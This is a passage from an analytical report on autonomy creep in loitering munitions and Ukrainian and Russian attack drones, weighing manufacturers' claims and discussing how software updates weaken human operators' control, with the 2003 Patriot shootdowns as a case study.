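### What STM has added since

STM writes on its current product page, *KARGU*, that the strike "is fully performed by the operator". Elsewhere it says the Kargu detects and engages targets entirely under operator control. Over the same period, STM has developed several additions for the Kargu, including a pod and software for diving on a target when jamming blocks satellite navigation.

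Another addition is a seeker that detects radio transmitters, such as the controllers of first-person-view drones. In 2025 STM called the Kargu with this seeker "fully autonomous". According to the product page, however, the seeker only finds the transmitter, and the operator steers towards it by camera. The page also states that work continues on a version that would fly to a selected transmitter and dive on it.

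The swarm software changes the operator's job the most. STM (2026) announced that one operator had launched 20 Kargus in a Turkish military exercise near İzmir on 20 May 2026, and that the drones detected and classified targets autonomously and struck them with live warheads. STM's general manager called this the "fully autonomous destruction of targets". STM had earlier said that the software lets each drone make its own decisions without a central command unit.

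This is a manufacturer's report of an official exercise that military delegations from many countries watched. The delegations could see the drones take off and explode, but could not tell from a viewing stand who or what had chosen the targets. One person could hardly have steered 20 simultaneous dives by hand, but the operator could have marked the targets beforehand, as in Auterion's demonstrations. STM's announcement refers to "designated targets". But STM also says that drones in the swarm can distinguish people from vehicles and attack whichever suits their warhead, which goes well beyond following a marked target.

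The Kargu is thus a clearer example of autonomy creep than the Harpy. A drone that one soldier operated in 2018 can now attack in a group that divides targets among its members. STM says it has exported the Kargu to 15 countries, but does not say which of them have the swarm software.

### Lancet

The Russian company ZALA Aero, part of the Kalashnikov group, makes the Lancet, which Russia has used in large numbers in Ukraine since October 2022. The Lancet-3 weighs about 12 kilograms and has a range of about 40 kilometres. According to the Kyiv Independent, a longer-range reconnaissance drone normally finds the target before a crew launches the Lancet. People have therefore usually chosen the target before launch, so recognition software would mainly help the Lancet find it again and stay on it during the dive.

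ZALA advertised the Lancet-3 as able to find and strike a given target autonomously. Reports that it was doing so in combat appeared in October 2023. The EurAsian Times' *Target Acquired! Russia's Notorious Lancet Kamikaze Drone Can Now Hunt Targets* described strikes on a rocket launcher and a Czech-made self-propelled gun as automatic. Its evidence was a claim by a Russian Telegram channel and a video showing a faint green box around the aiming mark. Breaking Defense, a defence news site, explained that a box that follows a moving target requires some form of object recognition. But video alone cannot show whether the software was guiding the weapon or only highlighting the target for a person steering it.

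*The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Stepanenko, 2025), a report for the Institute for the Study of War, describes footage from January 2024 in which a Lancet-3 locked on to an armoured vehicle, then turned aside at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. This was an error in tracking, since the weapon had already locked on to a plausible target. An operator who trusted the lock would have had almost no time to correct it. Other videos show successful strikes on artillery and rocket launchers, but Stepanenko found none of Lancets attacking camouflaged targets.

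In February 2024 the journalist David Hambling suggested that Russia had switched the feature off. About two weeks later, SOFX's *Russia's Lancet Drone May Have Autonomous Targeting Capabilities* (2024) reported that the Lancet's display, which had previously shown only "target lock", now named the type of vehicle. Both reports could be true if ZALA withdrew one version of the software and introduced another, but only the display may have changed. Because a munition flies once, a manufacturer can install new software in the next batch without updating weapons already in the field. Two Lancets that look the same may therefore behave differently, and the explosion destroys much of the evidence.

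In June 2025, Stepanenko judged that drones of this kind still depended on people to tell targets apart, but the claims have continued. *"Lancet" with AI destroyed Western equipment* (2026), published in May by the Russian site www1.ru, relayed a collection of strikes by Lancets with a guidance and recognition system called IRRA. It listed 13 targets, including a tank, two radar stations, three pick-up trucks carrying personnel and a minivan. The collection covers only successes, so it does not show how often the system fails, and the list does not establish that the software chose any of the targets. The minivan would be the hardest case for such software, because a camera can show its shape but usually not whether soldiers or a family are using it.

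Reports can also apply claims about one weapon's AI to another weapon. In March 2022, photographs from Kyiv showed unexploded examples of ZALA's other loitering munition, the KUB. The wreckage showed that Russia was using the KUB and that it carried metal balls to injure people. Many English-language reports also said it used AI to recognise targets. Bode and Watts traced this claim to a Kalashnikov fact sheet about a recognition technology that ZALA was developing, but the fact sheet did not mention the KUB.

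### What Bode and Watts found in 24 weapons

Bode and Watts compared 24 loitering munitions by companies in ten countries. The detailed entries are in Watts and Bode (2023), *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue*. They chose weapons from established producers (eight from Israel and four from the United States), weapons from newer producers such as Turkey and Poland, and weapons that had been used in combat. They also included a few that never entered service. They excluded weapons used by non-state groups. They also excluded the Iranian Shahed, which Russia calls the Geran, partly because it flies to preset coordinates and does not loiter.

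| Feature, as advertised or described | Munitions out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Some automatic navigation | 24 |
| Use in populated areas | 18 |
| A fragmentation warhead for use against people | 14 |
| Software that recognises targets or objects | At least 8 |
| Any reference to AI in targeting | 2 (Kargu-2 and Lancet-3) |

Bode and Watts found that manufacturers describe most of the 24 munitions as having a human in the loop, and that a majority reportedly let the operator call off a strike. They also concluded that many have a "latent" ability to identify, select and strike targets without further human intervention. The evidence for this second conclusion is weaker. Most designs would need recognition software to have such an ability, but the software may do no more than draw a box on a screen. The eight munitions with recognition software also include the KUB, although Bode and Watts found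 the evidence that it uses AI unclear.

The catalogue covers deliberately selected weapons, so its proportions do not apply to all loitering munitions. Its preferred sources were manufacturers and defence ministries, followed by press reports, other catalogues and social media. The catalogue warns that manufacturers may exaggerate autonomy to attract buyers and play it down before international bodies. It also states that it cannot establish whether armed forces use the latent functions. It is therefore most reliable as a record of what companies were willing to advertise by early 2023.

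### Weaker control or greater precision

In a post on an ICRC blog, Bode and Watts (2023) argue that loitering munitions set problematic precedents for human control and that states need binding rules. As more armed forces buy weapons that do part of the targeting, they argue, a smaller role for the operator comes to seem acceptable without open debate. The operator may still have to approve each strike, but with too little time or information to refuse one. Soldiers who launch small munitions near the front work under stress and may accept whatever target the software proposes. The maker of the Warmate claims that one person can control ten at once. If all ten needed a decision within the same minute, that person would have six seconds for each.

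Defenders of loitering munitions compare them with the weapons soldiers would otherwise fire. A mortar crew cannot call back a shell, but Elbit, the Israeli maker of the SkyStriker, says its operators can abort an attack up to two seconds before impact. Many loitering munitions also have small warheads. In an influential early study, Dan Gettinger and Arthur Holland Michel suggested that time over the target may help operators distinguish fighters from civilians better than they could with mortars, rockets or small missiles.

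Bode and Watts reply that manufacturers have a commercial interest in calling their weapons precise. A precise weapon can still aim at the wrong target. Bode and Watts add that the Kargu-2 and the Lancet-3 can reportedly carry thermobaric warheads, which ignite a cloud of fuel and cause a larger blast than ordinary explosives.

The comparison with mortars is convincing when the munition has a working data link and the operator has time to watch. But the munition's advantage over mortars comes from tasks the operator still performs. An update that gives identification or final approval to software would remove this advantage while leaving the weapon just as accurate. Jamming can remove it too. The abort function is therefore a poor argument for a version that can attack without a link. Manufacturers also advertise this function without saying how often operators use it.

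STM's publicity is some evidence that standards are slipping. In 2021 the company stopped calling the Kargu autonomous after the reports from Libya, presumably because it expected customers or the public to object. In 2026 it celebrated "fully autonomous destruction" by the same weapon after an exercise that Turkey's defence minister attended. One company's advertising does not establish an international norm, but the change is in the direction Bode and Watts warned of.

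## Drone updates in the war in Ukraine

A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small aircraft whose pilot wears goggles that show video from its camera. In Ukraine, both armies load these drones with explosives and crash them into their targets. The pilot depends on two radio signals, one carrying commands to the drone and one carrying video back. Both signals often fail in the last part of the flight, so manufacturers have automated that part.

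### Jamming and the last part of the flight

Jammers broadcast radio noise on the frequencies that drones use. The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025), based on 18 months of visits to manufacturers, test ranges and front-line units, describes jammers as standard around command bunkers and artillery positions. Armies also mount them on air-defence systems, rocket launchers and tanks. A drone is therefore most likely to lose contact with its pilot when it is near a valuable target. Hills and the curvature of the Earth can also block the signal as the drone descends.

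In 2025, Russian jammers stopped two ordinary drones that a Ukrainian crew had sent against a warehouse near the village of Borysivka. For the third attempt, a pilot called Lipa flew a Bumblebee, an American-designed drone with onboard AI. Lipa and his navigator chose a building, checked it against a map and flipped a switch that handed control to the drone. The drone lost its signal on the way down but still hit the wall, though nobody knows whether the explosion hurt anyone inside.

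Autonomy is one way to counter jamming, but some crews instead fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which keeps the pilot in control until impact. Mykyta Rozhkov of the Ukrainian manufacturer Frontline Robotics says that autonomy also lets one operator control more drones, which matters to a country with fewer people than its enemy. Armed forces would therefore have a reason to keep adding autonomy even if jamming stopped.

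| Stage | What the machine does | What the operator still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Manual flight | Keeps itself level | The route, the target, the strike and whether to abort |
| Target lock | Follows a marked object and dives on it | Which object to attack; whether to abort, while the link works |
| Navigation without satellites | Finds its position by comparing camera pictures with stored maps | The destination and usually the target |
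| Target proposals | Marks possible targets in the video | Which proposal to accept |
| Coordination | Launches, moves and holds several drones | Which drones attack, and what |

Manufacturers did not add these functions in a strict order, and a drone can have one without the others.

### Target lock

NORDA Dynamics, a Ukrainian company founded in 2024, makes a module called Underdog that attaches to other companies' drones. The pilot flies towards the target, places a cursor on a building or vehicle and selects "pixel lock", and the module steers the drone into it. NORDA first tested it on stationary objects, and early modules could take over for the last 400 metres. After repeated updates, the software could follow moving vehicles. By summer 2025 its fifth version worked from 2,000 metres. NORDA had produced five versions in about a year and a half, or roughly one every four months. By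 the end of 2025 it had supplied more than 50,000 modules to front-line units, according to The New York Times.

If the link fails just after the pilot locks onto a target, nobody can call off the strike, and the longer range extends that period. Small attack drones can reach about 110 kilometres an hour, and at that speed they cover the old range of 400 metres in 13 seconds and the new range of 2,000 metres in about a minute. The pilot may also have to choose the target from a distance at which a car looks one-fifth as large, although Underdog shows an enlarged picture of it.

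The newspaper's reporter watched a test in which an unarmed drone chased a car for half an hour. The driver could not shake it off. The pilot broke off the drone's dives at the last moment, which he could do only because he still had a link to it. The test took place in daylight, at low speed and with no other vehicles or trees in the way. It is good evidence that the tracking works in easy conditions, but little evidence of how well it would follow a lorry in traffic.

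A rival module, the TFL-1 from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, takes over guidance for the last 500 metres, according to Tech.eu's *The Fourth Law secures funding for autonomous defencetech robotics* (2025). Litnarovych reported for UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government-backed outlet, that in September 2025 the drone maker Vyriy began fitting the TFL-1 as standard to its Vyriy-10, already one of the most widely used drones at the front. A unit that reordered the Vyriy-10 would now receive terminal guidance without asking for it. On 1 December 2026, Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Companies The Fourth Law and Odd Systems Join Forces* (2026) reported that The Fourth Law had joined with a camera maker to produce more autonomy systems.

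The largest published orders are for Auterion's modules. The Pentagon agreed to pay $50 million, or about $1,500 each, for 33,000 kits that convert manually flown drones, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Auterion to deliver 33,000 AI drone strike kits to Ukraine*. Euromaidan Press' *FT*, citing the Financial Times, reported that the kits were due by the end of 2025. In July 2026 Auterion began delivering 50,000 Shrike drones, built by Ukraine's Skyfall and fitted with Auterion's module. Germany is paying for them, according to a defence source cited in *Skyfall and Auterion delivering Shrike UAVs with Skynode S autonomy to Ukraine* (Rozouvan, 2026). A company representative told Breaking Defense that earlier deliveries to Ukraine totalled about 40,000, so the new order should bring the total to about 90,000. These company figures count units sent and do not show how many crews used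 the guidance.

### Navigation without satellites

Drones that fly hundreds of kilometres into Russia need another way to navigate, because Russia has blocked satellite navigation over the front and its own western regions. The US company Vermeer sells a module that locates the drone by comparing pictures from two cameras with three-dimensional maps stored on board. Soldiers were attaching it to long-range drones by summer 2025. Vermeer's founder and an employee told The New York Times that the module had guided drones to verified hits, but the company does not discuss individual strikes.

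In Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, Ukraine launched drones from trucks that it had secretly brought to Russian air bases. After losing their signal, the drones continued along programmed routes and hit their assigned targets automatically, according to the Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026). People had chosen those targets beforehand. Choosing targets in advance works well for a parked bomber, which will probably still be a military target when the drone arrives, but less well for a road or a building that civilians may enter during the flight.

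Autonomy is less developed in ground vehicles than in aerial drones. Militarnyi's *Farsight Vision Presents Navigation Module for UGVs That Operates Without GPS* (2026) describes a laser module that helps an operator work out where a vehicle is. The maker planned that by the end of 2026 vehicles would be able to return by themselves after losing contact, first over several kilometres and later over 30 to 40.

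### Target proposals and the Bumblebee

The Bumblebee comes from a group of ventures founded by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, now called Perennial Autonomy and previously Swift Beat and Project Eagle. Its software draws green squares around foot soldiers, bunkers, vehicles and other drones, often before the pilot has noticed them. A source close to the company told Rozouvan (2026, *Tens of thousands of Perennial Autonomy's Bumblebee V1 UAVs in Ukraine*) that the operator then chooses from these, and that the company had deliberately built the drone not to be fully autonomous.

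The Bumblebee is the best-documented example of a drone that gained abilities during combat use. Ukrainian brigades began testing it in the winter of 2024–25, with the maker's engineers on call. Pilots told The New York Times that developers logged and analysed data from combat flights, then released updates that crews could download remotely. An early strike hit the entrance to a cellar. In January 2025 a Bumblebee stopped a moving truck. In April, after more updates, two of them disabled a moving armoured vehicle that carried a jammer and heavy protection against drones. The drone progressed from fixed targets to protected moving ones within about four months, though the published accounts do not give the interval between updates.

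By spring 2025 the maker was claiming more than 1,000 combat flights in its sales pamphlet. A year later, Rozouvan's source said that Ukraine had received tens of thousands of the first model. Independent evidence comes from a Russian drone manufacturer. Two days after the strike on the armoured vehicle, it published its analysis of a captured Bumblebee and concluded that the drone could operate in "total radio silence". The manufacturer had no reason to overstate the abilities of an American company's drone, but it did not know how often the drone succeeded.

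### Coordination between drones

Pasika, a system from the Ukrainian company Sine Engineering, lets one pilot launch dozens of drones, send them to a point on the map and hold them there. Pilots don't have to fly the drones to the front by hand, a trip that often takes more than 20 minutes. People still choose every target, and pilots take over the waiting drones to fly the attacks by hand. Pilots can also pass control of a drone to one another. At a training session watched by The New York Times, teams used the system to gather five drones.

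Pasika could be combined with target lock, so that pilots would not need to fly the attacks either. Auterion (2026) advertises the new Shrikes as having "terminal guidance today and a software path to swarming". Ukraine is receiving 50,000 of these drones, and an update may later add swarming to them. An official who reviewed the Shrike on delivery would have to decide whether to assess swarming too.

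### Claimed hit rates

The Fourth Law has published several figures for how much its TFL-1 autonomy module improves FPV drones. dev.ua's *The founder of miltech startup TheFourthLaw said the company's autonomy module increases* quotes founder Yaroslav Azhnyuk as saying that it makes them two to three times as effective. Tech.eu gave two to five times in July 2025, and Azhnyuk told Litnarovych two to four times in September. A fivefold gain is possible only if no more than one manual flight in five succeeded, so the highest figure may come from heavily jammed areas. None of the three sources gives a baseline or the number of flights.

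| Claim | Who made it | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The TFL-1 multiplies successful missions by 2 to 5 | The Fourth Law | A brigade commander says that it works, but gives no rate |
| The first 10 launches with the TFL-1 all hit | A report on a front-line unit's tests | None for later launches |
| The Bumblebee scores direct hits over 70% of the time | The maker's sales pamphlet | Pilots describe individual hits |
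| Underdog can lock on from 2,000 metres | NORDA | A reporter saw it follow a car less than 1,600 metres away |

The commander is Colonel Ruslan Shevchuk of the 58th Brigade, who told dev.ua that his pilots had used the module since March 2025. The figure of ten hits comes from a Le Monde article that RBC-Ukraine summarised. Ten hits in ten attempts is not conclusive, because a drone that hits three times out of four would do the same in about 6 per cent of ten-attempt trials.

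The Bumblebee's 70 per cent hit rate refers to hits "via autonomous terminal guidance", which may leave out drones lost on the way. If a unit launches 100 drones, 60 reach the target area and 42 hit, the hit rate is 70 per cent for the guidance but only 42 per cent for all the drones launched. Technicians who work with such weapons, including a captain in a brigade that flies Bumblebees, told The New York Times that the weapons tend to be brittle and less accurate than those under skilled human control. The modules could still help, as their manufacturers claim, because software may do worse than a good pilot with a clear signal but much better than the same pilot without a signal.

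### Russia's Geran, V2U and Molniya

The Lancet already had a form of target lock in 2023. The Geran, Russia's version of the Shahed, had no pilot and flew to preset coordinates. Image recognition lets its software decide on arrival where to strike, which people previously decided before launch.

UNITED24 Media reported that Ukraine had shot down a Shahed equipped with machine vision for terminal guidance. The drone reportedly used an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that Russia also puts in its newer V2U strike drone. Ukrainian general Vladyslav Klochkov has claimed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*, that a version called the MS001 "sees, analyzes, decides, and strikes without external commands". Finding the computer in the wreckage doesn't prove that the drone chose its own target, because the computer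 could also keep the drone pointed at a target that people had chosen. Russia is also changing the aircraft. *Russia's Jet-Powered Shahed Drones Are Quickly Evolving* (Altman, 2026) describes a jet-powered Geran-4 that uses speed and altitude to evade cheap interceptors.

The evidence is stronger for the Molniya, a small winged drone. On 6 July 2026 one of them killed three civilians near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, explains why Ukrainian investigators believe it was autonomous. The drone had a camera but no antenna for contact with an operator, and it flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted. Its Nvidia computer was not encrypted, so experts could examine the terrain pictures it used for navigation and code that showed which kinds of target it was trained to recognise. They think a crew programmed it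 to fly to the petrol station, where the software would choose a target, such as a propane tank. According to Digi.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina*, the drone crashed into a wall and the debris killed the three people.

This is much better evidence than the UN panel had for the Kargu in Libya, because people have read the software, though they work for one side in the war. The newspaper's reporters photographed the computers in two other Molniyas, but their article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research centre in Washington, told the newspaper that the Nvidia chips were the best evidence that Russia is experimenting with AI, a more cautious claim than the investigators made. The missing antenna supports the claim that nobody steered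 the drone at the end, but a drone flying to a stored position would also lack one. The conclusion that the software selected a target therefore depends mainly on the code.

The case would also test the definitions that diplomats discussed in Geneva. A crew chose the petrol station but left the choice of tank to software. Under the chair's draft of June 2026, Russia could have argued that the station was the specific target and that people had determined it. That argument is harder to make under the wording the Group adopted in September, because no one was operating the drone when the software selected the tank.

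The number of such Molniyas that Russia has launched is unclear. Ukraine says that Russia has been testing them in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. sUAS News' *Ukraine's Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped "Molniya" Drones for the First Time* (2026) dates the first interceptions to late June. *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния" зі штучним інтелектом у Запоріжжі* (Костенко, 2026) reports that the Ukrainian radio specialist Serhii Beskrestnov, known as "Flash", said on 3 July that Russia had begun using them on a mass scale in Zaporizhzhia. The drones could have been both in testing and in mass use if Russia was running a large experiment in one region.

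### Ukraine's own trials

Ukraine has also tested drones that choose their targets. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the drone maker Aero Center, told New Scientist about a test near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. Ten quadcopters flew several kilometres to a chosen area and switched to what he called "Terminator mode", in which onboard AI found and attacked targets without a link to a person. Crews later flew other drones over the area and found that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers" and a truck. SOFX quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying that it was a one-time test.

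Kokhanovskyy's statements are the only evidence for this. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Ukraine's government has not confirmed the test. Kokhanovskyy sells drones, so he may have a reason to exaggerate, but he might also have had a reason to keep quiet, because he was admitting to something that Ukraine officially does not do.

The second report comes from a more senior source, Mykhailo Fedorov, who had just lost his post as defence minister. He said in July 2026 that Ukraine had carried out test strikes on occupied Crimea with a drone that picks targets without using a radio connection. He told Kramer (2026), in *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*, that the drone was not in mass production.

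### Routine use by late 2026

By August 2026, target lock was in routine use. Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with Ukraine's 413th drone regiment and a former pilot, said that month that a significant share of modern Ukrainian drones had it and that operators still chose the targets. Meduza reported the same month that machine vision had worked at scale only in the final stage of an attack, after an operator had chosen the target. But at the end of 2025, drones under full human control were still far more numerous and caused most battlefield wounds, according to The New York Times, and no later count shows that this has changed.

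Crews also regularly used camera navigation and, on the Bumblebee, software that proposed targets. 24 Канал reports that Ukraine's defence ministry has announced technology that automates up to 95 per cent of intercepting enemy drones, so that the operator only designates the target. The ministry was describing what developers had created, and such interceptors attack drones, not people. Swarms that divide targets among themselves remained mostly a sales promise. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* calls fully autonomous warfare an aspiration. The known cases of machines choosing targets are still trials, though the Russian trial may have been large.

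### Combat video as training data

Software that proposes targets or selects them autonomously needs recognition models, and Ukraine has an unusual amount of material for training them. In March 2026 its defence ministry announced that it would open millions of drone videos to Ukrainian and allied companies, according to The New York Times' *Ukraine to Make Drone Videos Available for Training A.I. Models* (2026). Kramer's *Enter the killer robots* (2026) reports that the library holds more than 5 million videos from surveillance and attack drones, with annotations that identify what the pictures show. A company that trains a model on them through the ministry's Avenger Labs programme must give the model to Ukraine. About 20 companies had expressed interest by May.

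The process can repeat, because crews who install the new models film their next attacks too. This can correct mistakes quickly, as the Bumblebee's updates did. But when jamming cuts the video link, footage of the last seconds of the flight, when terminal guidance steers the drone, may never reach the library. Footage from the front probably also contains few scenes of ordinary civilian life, so a model could learn to recognise a military truck very well without seeing many of the delivery vans it might confuse with one.

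Fedorov's aides told Kramer that the technology mostly identified equipment, not soldiers. But the library includes footage of people running and hiding as drones close in, and the Bumblebee already marks foot soldiers. Identifying people would therefore require new training but no new kind of data.

### Ukraine's rules and approvals

The defence ministry's rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify targets in the final stages of interception, according to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*. The same article reports that Ukraine has no official policy or framework for deploying AI-driven autonomous weapons. Small Wars Journal describes the verification rule instead as a ban on using AI in the final stage of interception. Read literally, that would rule out target lock, which Ukraine buys in large numbers, so UNITED24's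 version is more plausible. But it leaves unclear whether a pilot who verifies and marks a truck 2,000 metres away has met the requirement if the link then fails and the pilot cannot verify the target again.

Ukraine has an approval step for new drones, called codification, which enters a product in the military's supply catalogue. Units can buy codified drones through state procurement platforms, according to razomua.media's *FPV at the price of a smartphone*. 24 Канал's *Український FPV-дрон з ШІ навчився атакувати навіть після втрати зв'язку* (2026) reported that The Fourth Law and the manufacturer TAF Industries obtained codification in July 2026 for the Kolibri 10 Advance, a drone with a TFL-1 module. Adding a module to a drone can therefore bring it to officials' attention, but the catalogue entry does not show which software is on the module.

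Ukraine is a party to Additional Protocol I, so Article 36 obliges it to check whether new weapons are lawful. The ministry's rule governs how crews use a drone, and codification governs whether units can buy it, but neither is a legal review of an update. Ukraine may carry out such reviews without announcing them, since the protocol does not require states to publish the results. The public accounts of its AI policy do not establish whether a new software version would trigger a review.

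### Ethics in a war of survival

Some Ukrainians regard the ethical debate about these weapons as a luxury for countries at peace. Fedorov told The New York Times that Ukraine must field AI drones quickly and in large numbers or risk defeat. Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that a state facing an existential threat "will use whatever means possible". Fedorov also argues that machines should fight wherever possible to keep soldiers alive. If an update defeats a new kind of jamming, more people die each week that review delays it. Target lock may also protect civilians in some cases, because a manually flown drone that loses its link can crash with a live charge on board.

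Hoskins also called the human in the loop "a nonsensical argument", because operators come under pressure to defer to the machine. He may be right. If a pilot's approval is a weak safeguard, it is more important to review the software before it reaches the front.

Critics object most strongly to letting machines choose targets. Peter Asaro of the Stop Killer Robots campaign calls this "a moral line that should not be crossed". In Small Wars Journal, Gerald Mako argues that the laws of war require humans to judge whom to attack and how much harm to civilians is acceptable. He adds that drones without a communications link may leave no operator logs or video, which makes violations harder to prove and easier to deny. Mako also points out that armed forces designed their procedures for equipment that stays the same after purchase, not for equipment that an update can make far more capable a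 week later. Some developers are also uneasy. "I think we created the monster," said Nazar Bigun, who co-founded NORDA and writes its attack software.

The argument from survival is most convincing for target lock, where a person has picked the target and the drone would often be wasted without it. It is weaker for drones that pick their own targets, which Ukraine had not put into mass production after more than four years of full-scale war. Review also need not cause a long delay. Developers already check whether each version hits what it should, and a reviewer would also check what else it might hit. Ukrainians have a direct interest in the answer, because the three people who died in Zaporizhzhia were near a petrol station that a drone missed after its crew had chosen it as the target.

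## How the operator's job changes

A Ukrainian pilot who marks a truck and lets the drone dive on its own still decides what to attack, but may lose sight of the truck before the explosion. Other updates change the job further, and the operator may only approve targets that software has found, or watch the machine work and stop it when something looks wrong. The operator formally has the same authority in each case, because the drone won't attack anything the operator forbids, but that authority becomes harder to use.

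### From steering to watching

| Job | What the operator does | What the operator needs most | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Flies the drone into the target | Flying skill, and a link until impact | The drone misses |
| Marking | Picks an object and hands over the dive | A clear view before the dive, and a link to call it off | No attack starts |
| Approving | Accepts or rejects a target that software proposes | Time, and information to check the proposal | No attack starts |
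| Watching with a veto | Stops attacks that look wrong | Constant attention, knowledge of how the software fails, and a link | The attack goes ahead |

To have real control, an operator needs enough time, information about the target and its surroundings, the skill to judge that information and take over, a working link, and a command that stops the machine. Operators who steer the machine pick up some of that information while steering. For example, a pilot who keeps a truck in view for two minutes will probably notice that it has stopped outside a school. If the operator instead receives a picture of the truck with a green box around it, they have to look for the school, which may be outside the picture.

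Some of the information should also come from a source other than the software. An operator who has only the software's label and the camera picture it was based on can catch an obvious mistake, such as a tractor labelled as a tank, but can't tell a civilian truck from a military one of the same model.

### When the approval window becomes too short

Suppose a drone flies at 25 metres per second (90 kilometres an hour). Its software proposes a truck as a target from 1,000 metres away, and the operator must answer before the drone begins its dive, 250 metres from the truck. The drone covers those 750 metres in 30 seconds. If a proper check takes 5 seconds to look at the truck, 10 to compare its position with a map of friendly troops and civilian sites, and 5 to look for people nearby, the operator finishes with 10 seconds to spare.

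The manufacturer then retrains the recognition model to raise fewer false alarms. The new model needs a clearer picture, so it doesn't propose the truck until the drone is 700 metres away. The drone now has 450 metres to cover, which takes 18 seconds, and the operator must either skip part of the check or let the truck go.

The approve button, the operator's instructions and the list of automated functions do not change. The release notes would probably call the new model an improvement, and on a test range it would be one, because the operator there already knows that every truck is a target. A reviewer could find the problem by timing both the approval window and the operator's check, but only if someone asked for a review even though the model is more accurate.

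### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The best-documented case of upgrades changing an operator's job is the Patriot, a US Army ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Hawley, a psychologist who worked with the Patriot for more than 35 years, describes the case in *Patriot Wars* (2017). The system fires only if an operator authorises the shot in semi-automatic mode, but fires unless an operator stops it in automatic mode. When the Army introduced the Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. Later upgrades let the system attack ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for people to handle each step, and crews used automatic mode against Iraqi missiles in 1991. The Army was pleased with the results, came to rely on automatic mode, and reduced its crews' training and experience. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), Hawley writes that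 the crew's job had changed "by degrees" from manual control to supervision.

On the night of 22–23 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq and killed both men on board. The software had classified the jet as a missile of the kind that homes in on radars. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which found many contributing causes:

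- The software's criteria for such missiles were very broad, because they covered models from around the world and not just the threat from Iraq.
- The Tornado's identification system had a fault that its crew did not know about.
- The battery had not loaded one set of identification codes.
- Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider air traffic.
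- The Army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system.

The American inquiry placed more of the blame on the aircraft. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's failed transponder and concluded that the crew that shot it down had followed the rules.

The crew had about a minute to decide according to the British inquiry, but less than ten seconds according to Hawley's 2007 report. Even a minute would have been of limited use, because the crew had little to check the software against. They queried the Tornado's identification system and got no reply. Waiting would probably still have saved the jet, because the software would have reclassified it once it changed course.

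Commanders then ordered launchers onto standby so that someone could take a second look before each shot. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer only wanted to prepare and did not realise that the order approved a shot. The batteries were in automatic mode, so a launcher returned to ready would fire by itself. The interceptor found no missile and hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

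The Patriot made 11 engagements in the 2003 Iraq war, nine against Iraqi missiles and two against friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged at least eight of the nine missile interceptions successful and called the missile defence a substantial success. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, so two mistaken engagements was a low error rate. But because real targets were so rare, those two mistakes made up 18 per cent of all engagements. The board considered the largely automatic procedure suitable for heavy missile attacks but not for a sky full of friendly aircraft, and recommended giving operators more control.

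The Army had assessed how well people could operate the Patriot for about 20 years, but Hawley found that the assessors kept treating the upgraded system as a manual one. They focused on details like controls and display symbols, and people involved in development dismissed signs of trouble as training problems to fix later. During a test of software meant to correct the faults of 2003, similar mistakes were still far too frequent.

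### Twenty-eight air-defence systems

In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) looked for the same pattern in 28 air-defence systems from around the world and concluded that successive software updates had left operators with minimal but very complex roles. According to published sources, five short-range systems, including the Dutch-made Goalkeeper and the Russian Pantsir-S1, take about six seconds from detection to firing in automatic mode. Bode and Watts doubt that anyone can deliberate about a target and abort an attack in that time. They argue that, as with loitering munitions, such a small role has come to seem normal.

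Like the same researchers' later catalogue of loitering munitions, this study relies on public sources and cannot establish which modes crews use. The machine can react in six seconds, but an operator may have longer if the threat is still far away. Many short-range systems are also a ship's last defence against a missile, which may hit the ship if the system reacts too slowly.

Bode and Watts also studied four systems in detail. All four had been involved in shooting down airliners or friendly aircraft, so these cases cannot show how often supervision works. Automation was not clearly to blame in every case. In January 2020, an Iranian crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner, killing 176 people, after failing to reach their superiors and with about ten seconds to interpret the radar. Bode and Watts think the system was probably in manual mode, so a person apparently chose the target, but without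 enough time or information.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting correct information from the ship's combat system.

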